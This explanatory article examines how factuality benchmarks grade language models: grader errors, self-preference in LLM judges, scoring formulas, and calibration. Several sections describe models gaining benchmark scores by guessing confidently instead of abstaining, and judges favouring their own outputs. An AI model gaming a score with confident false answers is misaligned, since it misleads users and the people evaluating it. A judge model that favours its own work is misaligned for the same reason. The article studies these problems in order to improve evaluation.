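Automated graders make more mistakes when answers are more technical. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on questions about statutes, compared a grader's marks for GPT-4o's answers with those of human raters. The two agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The grader failed another 10.8% that the raters accepted, in some cases because the answers were right but less specific than the reference answer. It accepted only 0.9% that the raters failed. GPT-4o would score 72.0% by the raters' marks, compared with 62.1%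 by the grader's.

Some graders are too harsh and others are too lenient. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language test of how well models remember information about their users, examined the mistakes of two graders, POLLUX and DeepSeek-R1. When POLLUX made a mistake that could change the final mark, it was usually too harsh (63.8% of cases), whereas DeepSeek-R1 frequently accepted wrong answers. A developer who switches from POLLUX to DeepSeek-R1 could therefore see scores rise even though the model hasn't changed.

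Incomplete reference answers cause errors that a better grader alone can't fix. Feng and colleagues studied responses from five question-answering systems to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the older sets that SimpleQA was meant to replace. Annotators looked up the facts without seeing the reference answers. From their judgments, the researchers estimate that about 30% of the responses marked incorrect in the original dataset were correct, but only about 4% of those marked correct were wrong.

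A grader called FactForm accepts a response that matches the reference answer unless the response also contains a serious error. When there's no match, it consults a short note drawn from Wikipedia. The program searches for evidence using only the question, so a persuasive wrong answer can't influence what it finds. Correct responses lost 8.2% of the available credit under FactForm, compared with 19.8% when the same language model marked responses right or wrong from the references alone. But wrong responses received 7.3% of the available credit under FactForm, compared with 2.7% under the simpler grader.

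Looking up evidence lets a program accept many correct responses it would otherwise reject, but the program also accepts more wrong ones. This probably helps less on SimpleQA than on the older sets, because SimpleQA's writers chose questions with only one right answer.

A program that misreads a grader's output can report an absurd score even if every grade is right. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a study of models that back down when users object, describes one case. The grader labelled each response with a word such as CORRECT or INCORRECT. The program looked for "CORRECT" first, found it inside "INCORRECT", and reported that a very small model had scored 100% on TriviaQA questions. The researchers knew this was impossible because they had read some of the wrong answers. SimpleQA's single-letter grades avoid this bug.

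### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A long answer can contain dozens of facts, some right and some wrong, so one reference answer is not enough to check it. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) proposed breaking a response into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and counting how many of them a trusted source supports. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit because 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported facts.

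Suppose a model writes that Independence Day is a federal holiday in the United States, that it celebrates the adoption of the Declaration of Independence on August 5, 1776, and that Congress had voted for independence on July 2. A language model splits this into four claims: the day is a federal holiday, it celebrates the Declaration's adoption, the adoption took place on August 5, 1776, and Congress voted for independence on July 2. The program then retrieves passages about each claim from the chosen source, and a language model labels the claim as supported or not supported. The retrieved passages give July 4 as the date of adoption, so the third claim fails. The other three are supported, so the answer scores 75%.

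In general, the score of a response y is

f(y) = (number of supported facts in y) / (number of facts in y)

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the responses in which it didn't abstain. The result depends on how finely the first step divides the text. If it had separated "adopted in 1776" from "adopted on August 5", four of five claims would have had support, and the same passage would have scored 80%.

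Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind the formula: whether the source supports a claim isn't open to debate, every claim matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. They tested the method on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because this combination comes reasonably close to meeting those conditions. Equal weighting is the hardest assumption to defend, since a wrong cause of death counts no more than a wrong middle name. The formula also ignores what a response leaves out.

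A claim marked "not supported" isn't always false. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity AI, a chatbot with web search. Seven were judged unsupported based on the page as a whole, often because it didn't mention something it should have if the claim were true. One of these listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the actress Julia Faye's films, but neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentions the other. Those omissions are good evidence against the claim, but an omission is weaker evidence against a minor fact. Another three of the 30 were annotators' mistakes. In one case, a claim about the writer Zamfir Arbore was supported on the page of a newspaper he had worked for, but not on his own page.

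People did this first round of checking by hand, for about $4 per response. ChatGPT scored 58.3% and Perplexity AI 71.5%. Min and colleagues then automated the process and report that their estimates came within 2% of the scores based on human labels. That is accurate enough for comparing models, but it doesn't mean 98% of the individual labels were right, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in the total. The automated version let them score 6,500 responses that would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

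Later methods kept the basic steps and changed the source or the choice of claims. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of the original. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to test what models know about British government services, using answers generated from the government's website. It also describes two well-known variants from 2024. SAFE searches the internet for evidence, and VeriScore evaluates only verifiable claims, so it doesn't penalise a model for opinions or advice. Searching the web covers far more subjects than Wikipedia does, but makes it less safe to assume that the source doesn't contradict itself.

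*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) deals with this more directly. It introduces VERIFY, a method developed for responses to real users' requests. VERIFY considers whether each piece of content is verifiable, then searches the web and labels it supported, unsupported or undecidable. Its judgments correlated more strongly with human ratings than those of earlier methods did. The "undecidable" label avoids forcing a verdict when the evidence is unclear, but someone has to decide how to count it in the score. A response with seven supported claims, one unsupported and two undecidable scores 70% if the undecidable claims count against it and 87.5% if they are left out.

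### Planting errors to test the graders

Human ratings are expensive, so Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can we trust the judges?"), tested graders by adding errors to correct answers. For each of 100 questions with paragraph-length answers from Natural Questions, a language model wrote a faithful paraphrase of the answer and four versions with progressively more errors. A reliable grader should give each version a lower score than the one before.

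The Independence Day passage comes from their example. The first damaged version changes the date of the Declaration's adoption from July 4 to August 5, 1776. The second changes the year to 1781. By the fourth version, the holiday is "an unofficial event" and the colonies have escaped Spanish rule.

The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure how consistently scores fell as errors increased, with −1 meaning they always fell. Six open-weight models that graded each answer in a single step got between −0.70 and −0.86. RAGAS, a pipeline that splits the answer into claims and compares them with the reference, reached −0.95 using a different model, GPT-4o mini. The change of model could account for some of the improvement, but the claim-by-claim method itself also seems to help. Llama 3.3 70B got −0.86 when it graded in a single step, and −0.94 when it only split the answer into claims and a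 smaller specialised model checked them.

The test somewhat favours the claim-by-claim pipeline, which counts facts, because the researchers spread the damaged facts across the four versions in roughly equal shares. A grader that failed any answer with a serious error would do badly on this test, though that would be a sensible way to mark for many purposes. Some of the planted errors also left the answer to the original question intact, so it isn't obvious how much they should have lowered the score.

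### Checking image descriptions against a rubric

FACTS Multimodal, the part of Google's suite with questions about images, also checks individual facts, but annotators listed them in advance. For each of about 1,500 questions, they wrote a rubric of relevant facts and labelled the most important ones essential. The grader checks whether the response covers the essential facts and whether it avoids contradicting the rubric, the image or common knowledge. A response counts as accurate only if it passes both checks, so unlike FActScore, this method penalises omissions.

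One question asks for a description of a mural that shows the first nine letters of the alphabet, with H and I in yellow. A model's response covered all four essential facts but placed the artist's name in white text in a corner of the mural, when according to the rubric it is in black text underneath. The whole description failed because of that contradiction, even though the fact isn't essential.

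Gemini 2.5 Pro met the requirement to cover the essential facts more often than GPT-5 (67.7% of responses versus 59.9%), but GPT-5 more often met the requirement to avoid contradictions (64.7% versus 58.8%). Their overall accuracy was similar, at 46.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44.1% for GPT-5.

Cheng and colleagues compared the grader's decisions with those of human raters. The grader recognised only 64.2% of the responses that the raters judged to cover the essential facts. It caught 78.3% of the responses in which the raters found a contradiction, but the raters disagreed with 36.6% of the contradictions it reported. Wrongly marking facts as missing or contradicted fails good responses, so some of the low accuracy on this test probably comes from the grader.

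### One verdict on a whole response

FACTS Grounding has 1,719 human-written requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A model typically has to summarise the document or answer a question about it at some length. The test has no reference answers or rubrics, so the grader has to compare the response with the document itself.

The grader gives one verdict on the whole response and marks it inaccurate if even one informative claim lacks support in the document or the request. The Independence Day passage scored 75% when each claim counted separately, but it would fail under this rule. The rule is much harder on long responses. If 98% of a model's claims are grounded and its errors are independent, about 90% of its five-claim responses will pass, but only 67% of its twenty-claim responses will. A separate check disqualifies responses that are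 too vague to be useful.

Version 2 of the test, the one in the current suite, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as graders and averages their scores. Cheng and colleagues chose them by testing a range of models on 320 responses that people had rated. They also tried both the instructions from the first version of the test and a slightly modified set. They don't report counts, but their precision, recall and accuracy figures imply that people rated 252 of the responses as grounded and 68 as not grounded.

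| Grader | Grounded responses passed (of 252) | Ungrounded responses passed (of 68) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new instructions | 210 | 35 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5, new instructions | 183 | 22 | 71.6% |
| GPT-5, old instructions | 234 | 49 | 79.1% |
| A grader that passes everything | 252 | 68 | 78.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed about half of the ungrounded responses. GPT-5 passed about a third of them and wrongly failed 69 of the 252 grounded ones. Both agreed with people less often than a grader that passed every response would have.

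This doesn't make them useless, since a grader that passes everything can't distinguish a good model from a bad one. Cheng and colleagues selected the graders by macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to performance on grounded and ungrounded responses, and these two scored highest. But the table shows how much the results can depend on the instructions. GPT-5 passed 283 of the 320 responses (88%) with the old instructions and 205 of the same responses (64%) with the new ones, though Cheng and colleagues call the modification slight.

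The first version of the test had similar problems. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried seven sets of instructions on each of three graders: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Even with the instructions that worked best for each grader, the graders passed between 32% and 56% of the ungrounded responses. With a template named after SimpleQA, they passed between 89% and 98%. A grader that is good at comparing two names can still be bad at finding one unsupported sentence in a long summary.

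### What these errors do to a score

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the relation between a grader's errors and the score it reports:

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

The true share of good responses is θ, and the share that the grader passes is p. The grader passes a good response with probability q₁ and fails a bad one with probability q₀. So p is the sum of θq₁, the share of responses that are good and pass, and (1 − θ)(1 − q₀), the share that are bad and pass. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, q₁ is 210/252, or 83%, and 1 − q₀ is 35/68, or 51%.

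The table applies the formula to three imaginary models, using the graders' error rates with the new instructions.

| Truly grounded | Score from Gemini 2.5 Flash | Score from GPT-5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80.1% | 68.6% | 74.4% |
| 70% | 73.8% | 60.5% | 67.2% |
| 50% | 67.4% | 52.5% | 59.9% |

The models stay in the same order, but the gaps between them shrink a lot. A true difference of 40 points between the best and the worst appears as 14.5, because the best model scores considerably lower than it should and the worst scores higher.

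If we know the error rates, we can work backwards from the reported score to the true one:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting scores for the grader's error rates and reporting a confidence interval. The error rates come from a sample of responses that both people and the grader have marked.

The rates above aren't reliable enough to correct the FACTS leaderboard, though. The sample had only 68 ungrounded responses, so Gemini's 51% could easily be off by 12 points in either direction. The rates may also differ from one model's responses to another's. At the average rates, even a model that never gave a grounded response should score about 42% before the vagueness check, yet o3 scored 36.2% on the leaderboard. Either the graders let fewer of o3's ungrounded responses through or the vagueness check removed many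 of its responses. If the rates do vary between models, the graders could get the ranking wrong as well as the gaps between scores. Checking this would require human ratings of each model's responses.

### Graders that mark their own responses

The graders GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also take the grounding test. Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%) and GPT-5 (69.6%) come right behind the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Self-preference, the tendency of a model to rate its own output too highly, could explain these results, but so could models that are good at spotting unsupported claims being good at avoiding them. If there is favouritism, it doesn't seem to help every model from a grader's developer, because GPT-5.1 scored only 50.0% and o3 scored even lower.

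The leaderboard gives only the average of the two graders' scores. Publishing them separately would help detect self-preference. If GPT-5 scored its own responses higher than Gemini did, after adjusting for how strictly each grader scores other models, self-preference would be the most likely explanation.

Studies of self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own answers, have to separate it from real differences in quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) argues that earlier measurements confused the two. Using a measure designed to separate them, it still found some self-preference across the models it tested, though less in larger ones. Rewriting the responses in a uniform style reduced the bias, which suggests that models are partly responding to a familiar style.

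In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list, so there was no prose style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the raters didn't know who had made each selection. They gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true.

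Hiding authors' names from the grader is an easy precaution, but it may not be enough for FACTS Grounding, where the responses are long and their style could reveal who wrote them. The risk is smaller in short-answer tests, because a name or a date reveals little about its author and the grader has a reference answer to compare it with.

FACTS Grounding uses two graders to limit this kind of bias. Averaging halves the effect of one grader's preference for itself but can't remove mistakes that both make. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 errors that one automated judge made on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Three language models judged the same cases, and 55.8% of their verdicts repeated the first judge's mistake. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 27.5%.

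Running one grader several times, as FACTS Parametric does, helps even less with this problem. Feng and colleagues point out that averaging repeated runs reduces random variation but leaves a grader's consistent errors in place. Cheng and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with a mixed panel of Gemini, o3 and Grok 4 on that test, and the tested models ranked the same either way. This makes strong favouritism by Gemini unlikely in this case, but it doesn't rule out errors that all three graders share.

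## How is the score computed, and what behaviour does it reward?

After the grader has marked every response, the script combines the marks into a score. Suppose that on a test of N questions, a model gets c right and i wrong and leaves n unattempted. Two reasonable formulas for combining these counts can rank the same two models in opposite orders. The formula also affects whether a model should guess when it is unsure, because under some formulas a wild guess can only help, while under others the model does better to say "I don't know".

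### The formulas

Accuracy, which Wei and colleagues call "overall correct", is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, or c/N. A wrong answer and an abstention count the same, because neither adds to c.

Correct-given-attempted is c/(c + i), the share of attempted questions that the model gets right. Abstentions don't count, so a model that answers one question correctly and skips the other 999 scores 100%.

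SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of these two numbers, a type of average that stays close to the lower one. In terms of the counts, it is

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

A model that attempts every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that is right on 80% of its attempts needs to get only about 19% of all questions right to reach the same F-score.

Wei and colleagues also describe a penalty score. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs p points, so the average per question is

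(c − p × i) / N

Whoever runs the test has to choose p, which expresses how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

AA-Omniscience, the set of questions GPT-5 wrote from authoritative sources, uses this formula with p = 1. Jackson and colleagues multiply the result by 100 and call it the Omniscience Index, which runs from −100 to 100. A model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. Their grader has a fourth mark for partly correct answers, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8. These count as zero, like abstentions.

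### When a guess pays

When a model can either abstain or give an answer that has probability q of being right, the better choice depends on the scoring formula.

When the score is accuracy, a model should always answer. A right answer adds a point and a wrong one subtracts nothing, so a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score.

Under correct-given-attempted, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, guessing helps only if the guess's chance of being right is higher than the model's current score. A model that is right on 80% of its attempts would lower its score by adding answers with a 70% chance of being right. It could raise its score by answering only the questions it is most likely to get right, so this number is a poor target on its own.

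The F-score takes a little algebra. Write a for the number of attempts, c + i. Since 2c + 2i + n equals N + a, the F-score is 2c/(N + a). A guess adds 1 to a whether or not it is right, and adds q to c on average. The expected score therefore rises if

2(c + q) / (N + a + 1) > 2c / (N + a)

which simplifies to q > c/(N + a). The right-hand side is exactly half the current F-score.

Wei and colleagues show that a guess with a better than 50% chance of being right always raises the F-score, and they credit Adam Kalai with pointing out the problem. Under the formula, less likely guesses can also raise the score. A model with an F-score of 30% gains from any guess with a better than 15% chance of being right. This threshold falls as the F-score falls, so the metric rewards guessing most in the models with the least knowledge.

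Under a penalty p, the guess earns q − p(1 − q) on average. This is positive when q > p/(1 + p).

| Score | A guess pays when its chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% |
| Correct-given-attempted | the current score |
| F-score | half the current score |
| Penalty, p = 0.5 | 33% |
| Penalty, p = 1 (Omniscience Index) | 50% |
| Penalty, p = 3 | 75% |
| Penalty, p = 9 | 90% |

The penalty score's threshold has the advantage of not depending on how the model does on other questions. The score can also be very strict. At p = 9, a model must be right on more than 90% of its attempts to score above zero, and none of the eight models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 came close to that.

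### Two models, two winners

Haas and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA Verified. Claude Opus 4 skipped nearly two-thirds of the questions, while GPT-4o attempted almost all of them. Both models are old, and their scores are little guide to how current ones perform, but this difference makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

| | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Right (accuracy) | 19.2% | 34.4% |
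| Wrong | 16.3% | 62.6% |
| Not attempted | 64.5% | 3.0% |
| Correct-given-attempted | 54.1% | 35.5% |
| F-score | 28.3% | 34.9% |
| Penalty score, p = 1 (× 100) | +2.9 | −28.2 |

GPT-4o scores higher on accuracy and F-score. Claude Opus 4 scores higher on correct-given-attempted and, by 31 points, on the penalty score. The two would tie at a penalty of about 0.33 per wrong answer. GPT-4o is therefore the better model only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does less than a third as much harm as a right answer does good. That might be true for some low-stakes uses, but probably for few professional ones.

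If Claude Opus 4 had guessed on every question it skipped and been right 20% of the time, its accuracy would have risen from 19.2% to 32.1% and its F-score from 28.3% to 32.1%. The F-score would have risen because 20% is above the 14% threshold that the formula gives for this model. A developer tracking the F-score would have recorded an improvement, even though wrong answers would have gone from 16.3% to 67.9% of the test and the penalty score would have dropped from +2.9 to −35.8.

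Accuracy is an imperfect measure of what a model knows, because a model that often abstains may know the answers to some of the questions it skips. Claude Opus 4's 19.2% is best read as the share of questions it knew and was willing to answer, whereas GPT-4o's 34.4% probably includes some lucky guesses.

### Three "hallucination rates"

People often quote a model's hallucination rate without saying what it is a percentage of. The same marks can produce at least three versions of the rate.

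| Wrong answers as a share of | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 16.3% | 62.6% |
| Questions attempted | 45.9% | 64.5% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 20.2% | 95.4% |

Claude Opus 4 hallucinated on 16% or 46% of questions, depending on the measure, so an accurate figure could be used to praise or criticise it. GPT-4o looks nearly five times as bad as Claude by the bottom row of the table, but only 1.4 times as bad by the middle row.

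The share of all questions answered wrongly measures how often a user who asked similar questions would get a false answer. The share of attempted questions answered wrongly indicates how far to trust an answer the model gives. Jackson and colleagues use the remaining rate, which counts wrong answers as a share of all questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those where it abstained or gave a partial answer.

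All three rates reward abstention. A model that never answers gets a perfect 0% on two of them, and the other, a share of attempts, is undefined if there are no attempts. A hallucination rate therefore means little without the accuracy beside it. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, on the question set that Jackson and colleagues introduced. Judging by the "1B" in its name, it is a tiny model with about a billion parameters. By the formula, nearly all the questions it didn't get right must have ended in abstentions or partial answers.

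### Does right-or-wrong grading teach models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive post-training partly because the field's main tests reward guessing. They compare language models to students taking an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank. A student who wants the best mark should answer every question, and write "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn" when asked for a date.

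They show formally that if a binary grader gives each response either 1 or 0, and always gives 0 to an abstention, then some response other than "I don't know" has the highest expected score, whatever the model believes about the right answer. The proof is trivial, as they say, and the result generalizes the accuracy row of the table of thresholds.

Suppose two models know the same 70 answers on a 100-question test. Model A abstains on the other 30, while Model B guesses and gets three right. B scores 73 to A's 70, so B ranks higher on a leaderboard and a developer choosing between them would pick B, even though B made 27 false statements and A made none.

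Nine of the ten popular evaluations that Kalai and colleagues examined use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two multiple-choice tests, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's changes to a piece of software pass a set of tests. The exception is WildBench, where a language model rates responses from 1 to 10. Even there, the rating instructions suggest that admitting ignorance might score lower than a "fair" response with hallucinations. Four of the ten also use a language model to mark answers, so a confident bluff may sometimes pass as correct.

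Most of these tests aren't factuality suites, so a developer could run an excellent hallucination test and still choose a model that guesses, because that model does better on the nine other widely quoted tests. Kalai and colleagues therefore think that adding more hallucination tests won't be enough, and that the existing tests need new scoring.

The mathematical part of this is hard to dispute, but the causal part, that such grading is a major reason why today's models hallucinate, has weaker support. Ten evaluations are a small sample, and the survey shows what the tests reward, not how much developers respond to it. Binary grading may well push all developers towards guessing, but the results from SimpleQA Verified suggest that they have a good deal of freedom in how they respond. Anthropic and OpenAI faced much the same leaderboards, yet Claude Opus 4 left 64.5% of the questions unattempted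 and GPT-4o left 3.0%.

Kalai and colleagues point out that even a model with a search tool has reason to guess when the search finds no clear answer, as long as a blank gets no points.

### Stating the threshold in the question

Their proposed remedy is to tell the model how the test treats mistakes. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, and would state that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. With a penalty of p, guessing raises the expected score when q, the chance of being right, exceeds p/(1 + p). Setting p to t/(1 − t) makes that threshold equal to t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives 9. For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.

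Penalties for wrong answers are not new. Kalai and colleagues mention their use in several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, and researchers have already used them in hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions, and doing this in established tests such as SWE-bench instead of special hallucination tests.

The instruction matters because it lets a model adapt to the penalty. If the penalty is hidden, models that abstain often score better when it is high, and models that rarely abstain score better when it is low, as the comparison of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o shows. If the question states the penalty, a single model can in principle do best at every threshold by abstaining more often when the penalty is higher.

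Somebody still has to choose t, and no threshold suits every use, because a wrong dose in a hospital matters far more than a wrong name in a quiz. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty would reflect real-world harm, but that this is impractical. They accept somewhat arbitrary or even random thresholds, provided the model is told what the threshold is. Wei and colleagues likewise call the choice of penalty "somewhat arbitrary". This seems acceptable, since accuracy also involves a choice of penalty and sets it at zero, which is harder to defend than most alternatives.

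Sorting answers into "right", "wrong" and "don't know" also overlooks other useful behaviour, such as hedging, leaving out a doubtful detail or asking what the user meant. Kalai and colleagues call their own scheme a "false trichotomy" for this reason, though they think it is better than a choice between right and wrong. The scheme also treats all mistakes alike, so a birthday that is wrong by a day is scored the same as one that is wrong by a century. For long answers, they suggest it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination, based on the number of errors.

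Penalties for wrong answers can also reward refusing to answer too much. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that refused every question would get an Omniscience Index of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. They say that no real model came close to this, since even the one that refused most often attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a later version could lower the penalty to 0.5. A model that answered everything and was right half the time would then score 25 instead of 0, well above one that never answered. However, guesses with a 40% chance of being right would then raise a model's score on average.

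The scheme also relies on the model estimating reasonably well how likely it is to be right. If it is 90% confident on questions it gets right only 60% of the time, it will answer them at a threshold of 75%, even when told the penalty, and lose an average of 0.6 points on each (0.6 − 3 × 0.4).

### How SimpleQA measured calibration

Wei and colleagues measured calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, in two ways.

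Each model was first asked for its best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. The answers were then sorted into 15 equal bands of confidence, and the share of correct answers was calculated for each band. With a perfectly calibrated model, 75% of the answers given with 75% confidence would be right. The models' accuracy rose with their stated confidence but was consistently well below it. OpenAI's larger models, o1-preview and GPT-4o, were better calibrated than their smaller counterparts, o1-mini and GPT-4o mini.

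The other method estimates a model's confidence from how often it repeats an answer, without asking for a confidence estimate. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times, at a setting that lets the answers vary, and took the most frequent answer. If a model gives the same name 90 times out of 100, that can be treated as 90% confidence. They divided the questions into 30 equal groups by this frequency and checked the accuracy of each group. For every model, more frequent answers were more often right. For o1-preview, frequency and accuracy were roughly equal.

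At least one model's repeated answers were a good guide to its accuracy, even though its stated confidence was too high. A developer could use repetition to decide when a model should abstain, but asking each question 100 times is expensive. Wei and colleagues also grouped answers by matching the text, so "Sugeno" and "Michio Sugeno" could count as different answers and make a model seem less confident than it was. And repetition can't expose an error that a model makes consistently, because a model that gives the same wrong date 100 times will look completely confident.

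A well-calibrated model can still be bad at deciding when to abstain. Suppose a model is right on 38% of questions and states a confidence of 38% every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which questions to skip. To abstain well, it needs high confidence on the questions it gets right and low confidence on the others.

Both of Wei and colleagues' methods measure confidence, not whether a model abstains when it should. Kalai and colleagues propose testing abstention directly by asking a model the same questions with different stated confidence thresholds. As the threshold rises, a model with what they call behavioural calibration would answer fewer questions and get a larger share of its answers right. They leave open whether existing models do this.

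Kalai and colleagues warn that the training that turns a base model into an assistant may make calibration worse. They reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning.

### The AA-Omniscience results

AA-Omniscience partly follows Kalai and colleagues' proposal. Jackson and colleagues tell each model before it answers that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong, but they don't state the size of the penalty, so the model can't calculate the 50% threshold for answering.

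When the test came out in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but the penalty for wrong answers brought its index down to about −10. Its hallucination rate was 81%, which means it answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much weaker model with 16% accuracy, scored higher, at about −6, because it answered only 22% of the questions wrongly.

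Jackson and colleagues think that a model like Haiku could work well with search tools, since a model that recognises what it doesn't know can look it up. They also found that accuracy rose with model size, but larger models didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. The top model varied by subject, with Claude 4.1 Opus first in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

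Scores then rose quickly. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the original version with 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43. Fable's accuracy was 67%, so it must have been wrong on about 24% of the questions. By the same calculation, Claude 4.1 Opus, with 36% accuracy, was wrong on about 31%. About 31 of the 38 points between the two Claude models came from more right answers and only seven from fewer wrong ones, so most of the progress was in knowledge rather than restraint.

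In October, Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1 of the test and renamed the index the Net Score. Its rankings at the start of November 2026 were as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net Score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Carbon's 54 is not comparable with the 44 that Astra scored on the older questions.

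Fable's accuracy and Net Score imply that it was wrong on about 22% of the questions and abstained or gave a partial answer on 10%. Carbon's Net Score and hallucination rate imply that it was right on about 58.5%, wrong on 4.5%, and gave no answer or a partial one on 37%. Fable gave more correct answers than Carbon, but also nearly five times as many wrong ones. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 0.5, as Jackson and colleagues suggested for a future version, Carbon would score about 56 and Fable about 57. Carbon's eight-point lead therefore depends on a wrong answer subtracting as much as a right answer adds.

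Argon has an even lower hallucination rate but isn't among the top three on Net Score, so its accuracy can't be much above 48%.

These results also show a flaw in this version of the hallucination rate. On the original questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gave fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus (24% of the test against 31%) but had a higher hallucination rate (about 73% against 49%). The rate divides wrong answers by all the questions a model didn't get right, and Fable had far fewer questions in that second group. A model that learns new facts while making the same number of mistakes will appear to hallucinate more.

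This flaw affects a more prominent ranking, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which compares models' general ability using a weighted average of nine tests. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for 1 minus the hallucination rate. This is a step in the direction Kalai and colleagues want, because a widely quoted general index now penalizes wrong answers.

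But the combination has an odd effect. If A is a model's accuracy and H its hallucination rate, both written as fractions, one more guess raises this part of the index only when its chance of being right exceeds

1 / (3 − 2A − H)

For Gemini 4 Carbon, the threshold is about 58%, which is reasonable. For Claude Fable 5.1, it is about 100%, so Fable would gain almost nothing by replacing an "I don't know" with an answer that was certain to be right, because the rise in its hallucination rate would cancel the improvement in accuracy. If Artificial Analysis used the Net Score for the whole 15%, the threshold would be 50% for every model.

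## What do the suites catch when they are run during development?

Because a factuality score depends so much on the questions and the scoring, suites are most useful for comparisons. If one version of a model gets 55% and the next gets 45% on the same questions, either the model or the test has changed, and the developer can look for the cause.

### During training

Developers often describe their tests in a system card, a document published alongside a new model. The 2023 card for GPT-4 mentions automated evaluations that OpenAI built to compare checkpoints during training. Those evaluations looked for unwanted content rather than false statements, but a factuality suite can also compare checkpoints.

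Public before-and-after figures for factuality are harder to find, but *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) provides some. Their team at Thomson Reuters, the news and legal publisher, further trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-397B, for work in law, tax and journalism. Such training can erase some of a model's earlier knowledge, so the team put together a cheap set of tests to check what remained.

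Chen and colleagues' model rose from 73.0 to 78.5 on average across all their final benchmarks, but its factuality score fell from 76.2 to 73.7. Another version of the same model, which a related project had retrained to change its values, scored 71.7 on factuality. Anyone who looked only at the average would have missed both losses. Further training doesn't always lower factuality scores, since the team's smaller model, which started from a different version of Qwen, rose from 58.8 to 61.1. The results table gives no margins of error, so chance could account for some of these changes.

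### Knowledge lost in smaller models

Developers usually offer a cheaper, faster version of their best model, and factuality suites show how much accuracy users lose by choosing it. The FACTS results of December 2025 include three such pairs. The table gives the accuracy Cheng and colleagues report for each, with the larger or more expensive model first.

| Models | From a document | About an image | With web search | From memory |
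|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 2.5 Flash | 74.2 → 69.9 | 46.9 → 41.0 | 63.9 → 60.0 | 63.2 → 30.7 |
| GPT-5 → GPT-5 mini | 69.6 → 58.3 | 44.1 → 41.5 | 77.7 → 67.9 | 55.8 → 16.0 |
| Grok 4 → Grok 4 Fast | 54.7 → 43.1 | 25.7 → 17.7 | 75.3 → 67.3 | 58.6 → 15.8 |

Accuracy from memory drops by at least 32 points in every pair, while the drop on every other task is less than 12 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash is nearly as good as Pro at answering from a document or with a search engine, but it answers far fewer of these questions correctly from memory. A company could reasonably choose Flash to summarise its own reports, but it would be a bad choice for a quiz app with no search tool.

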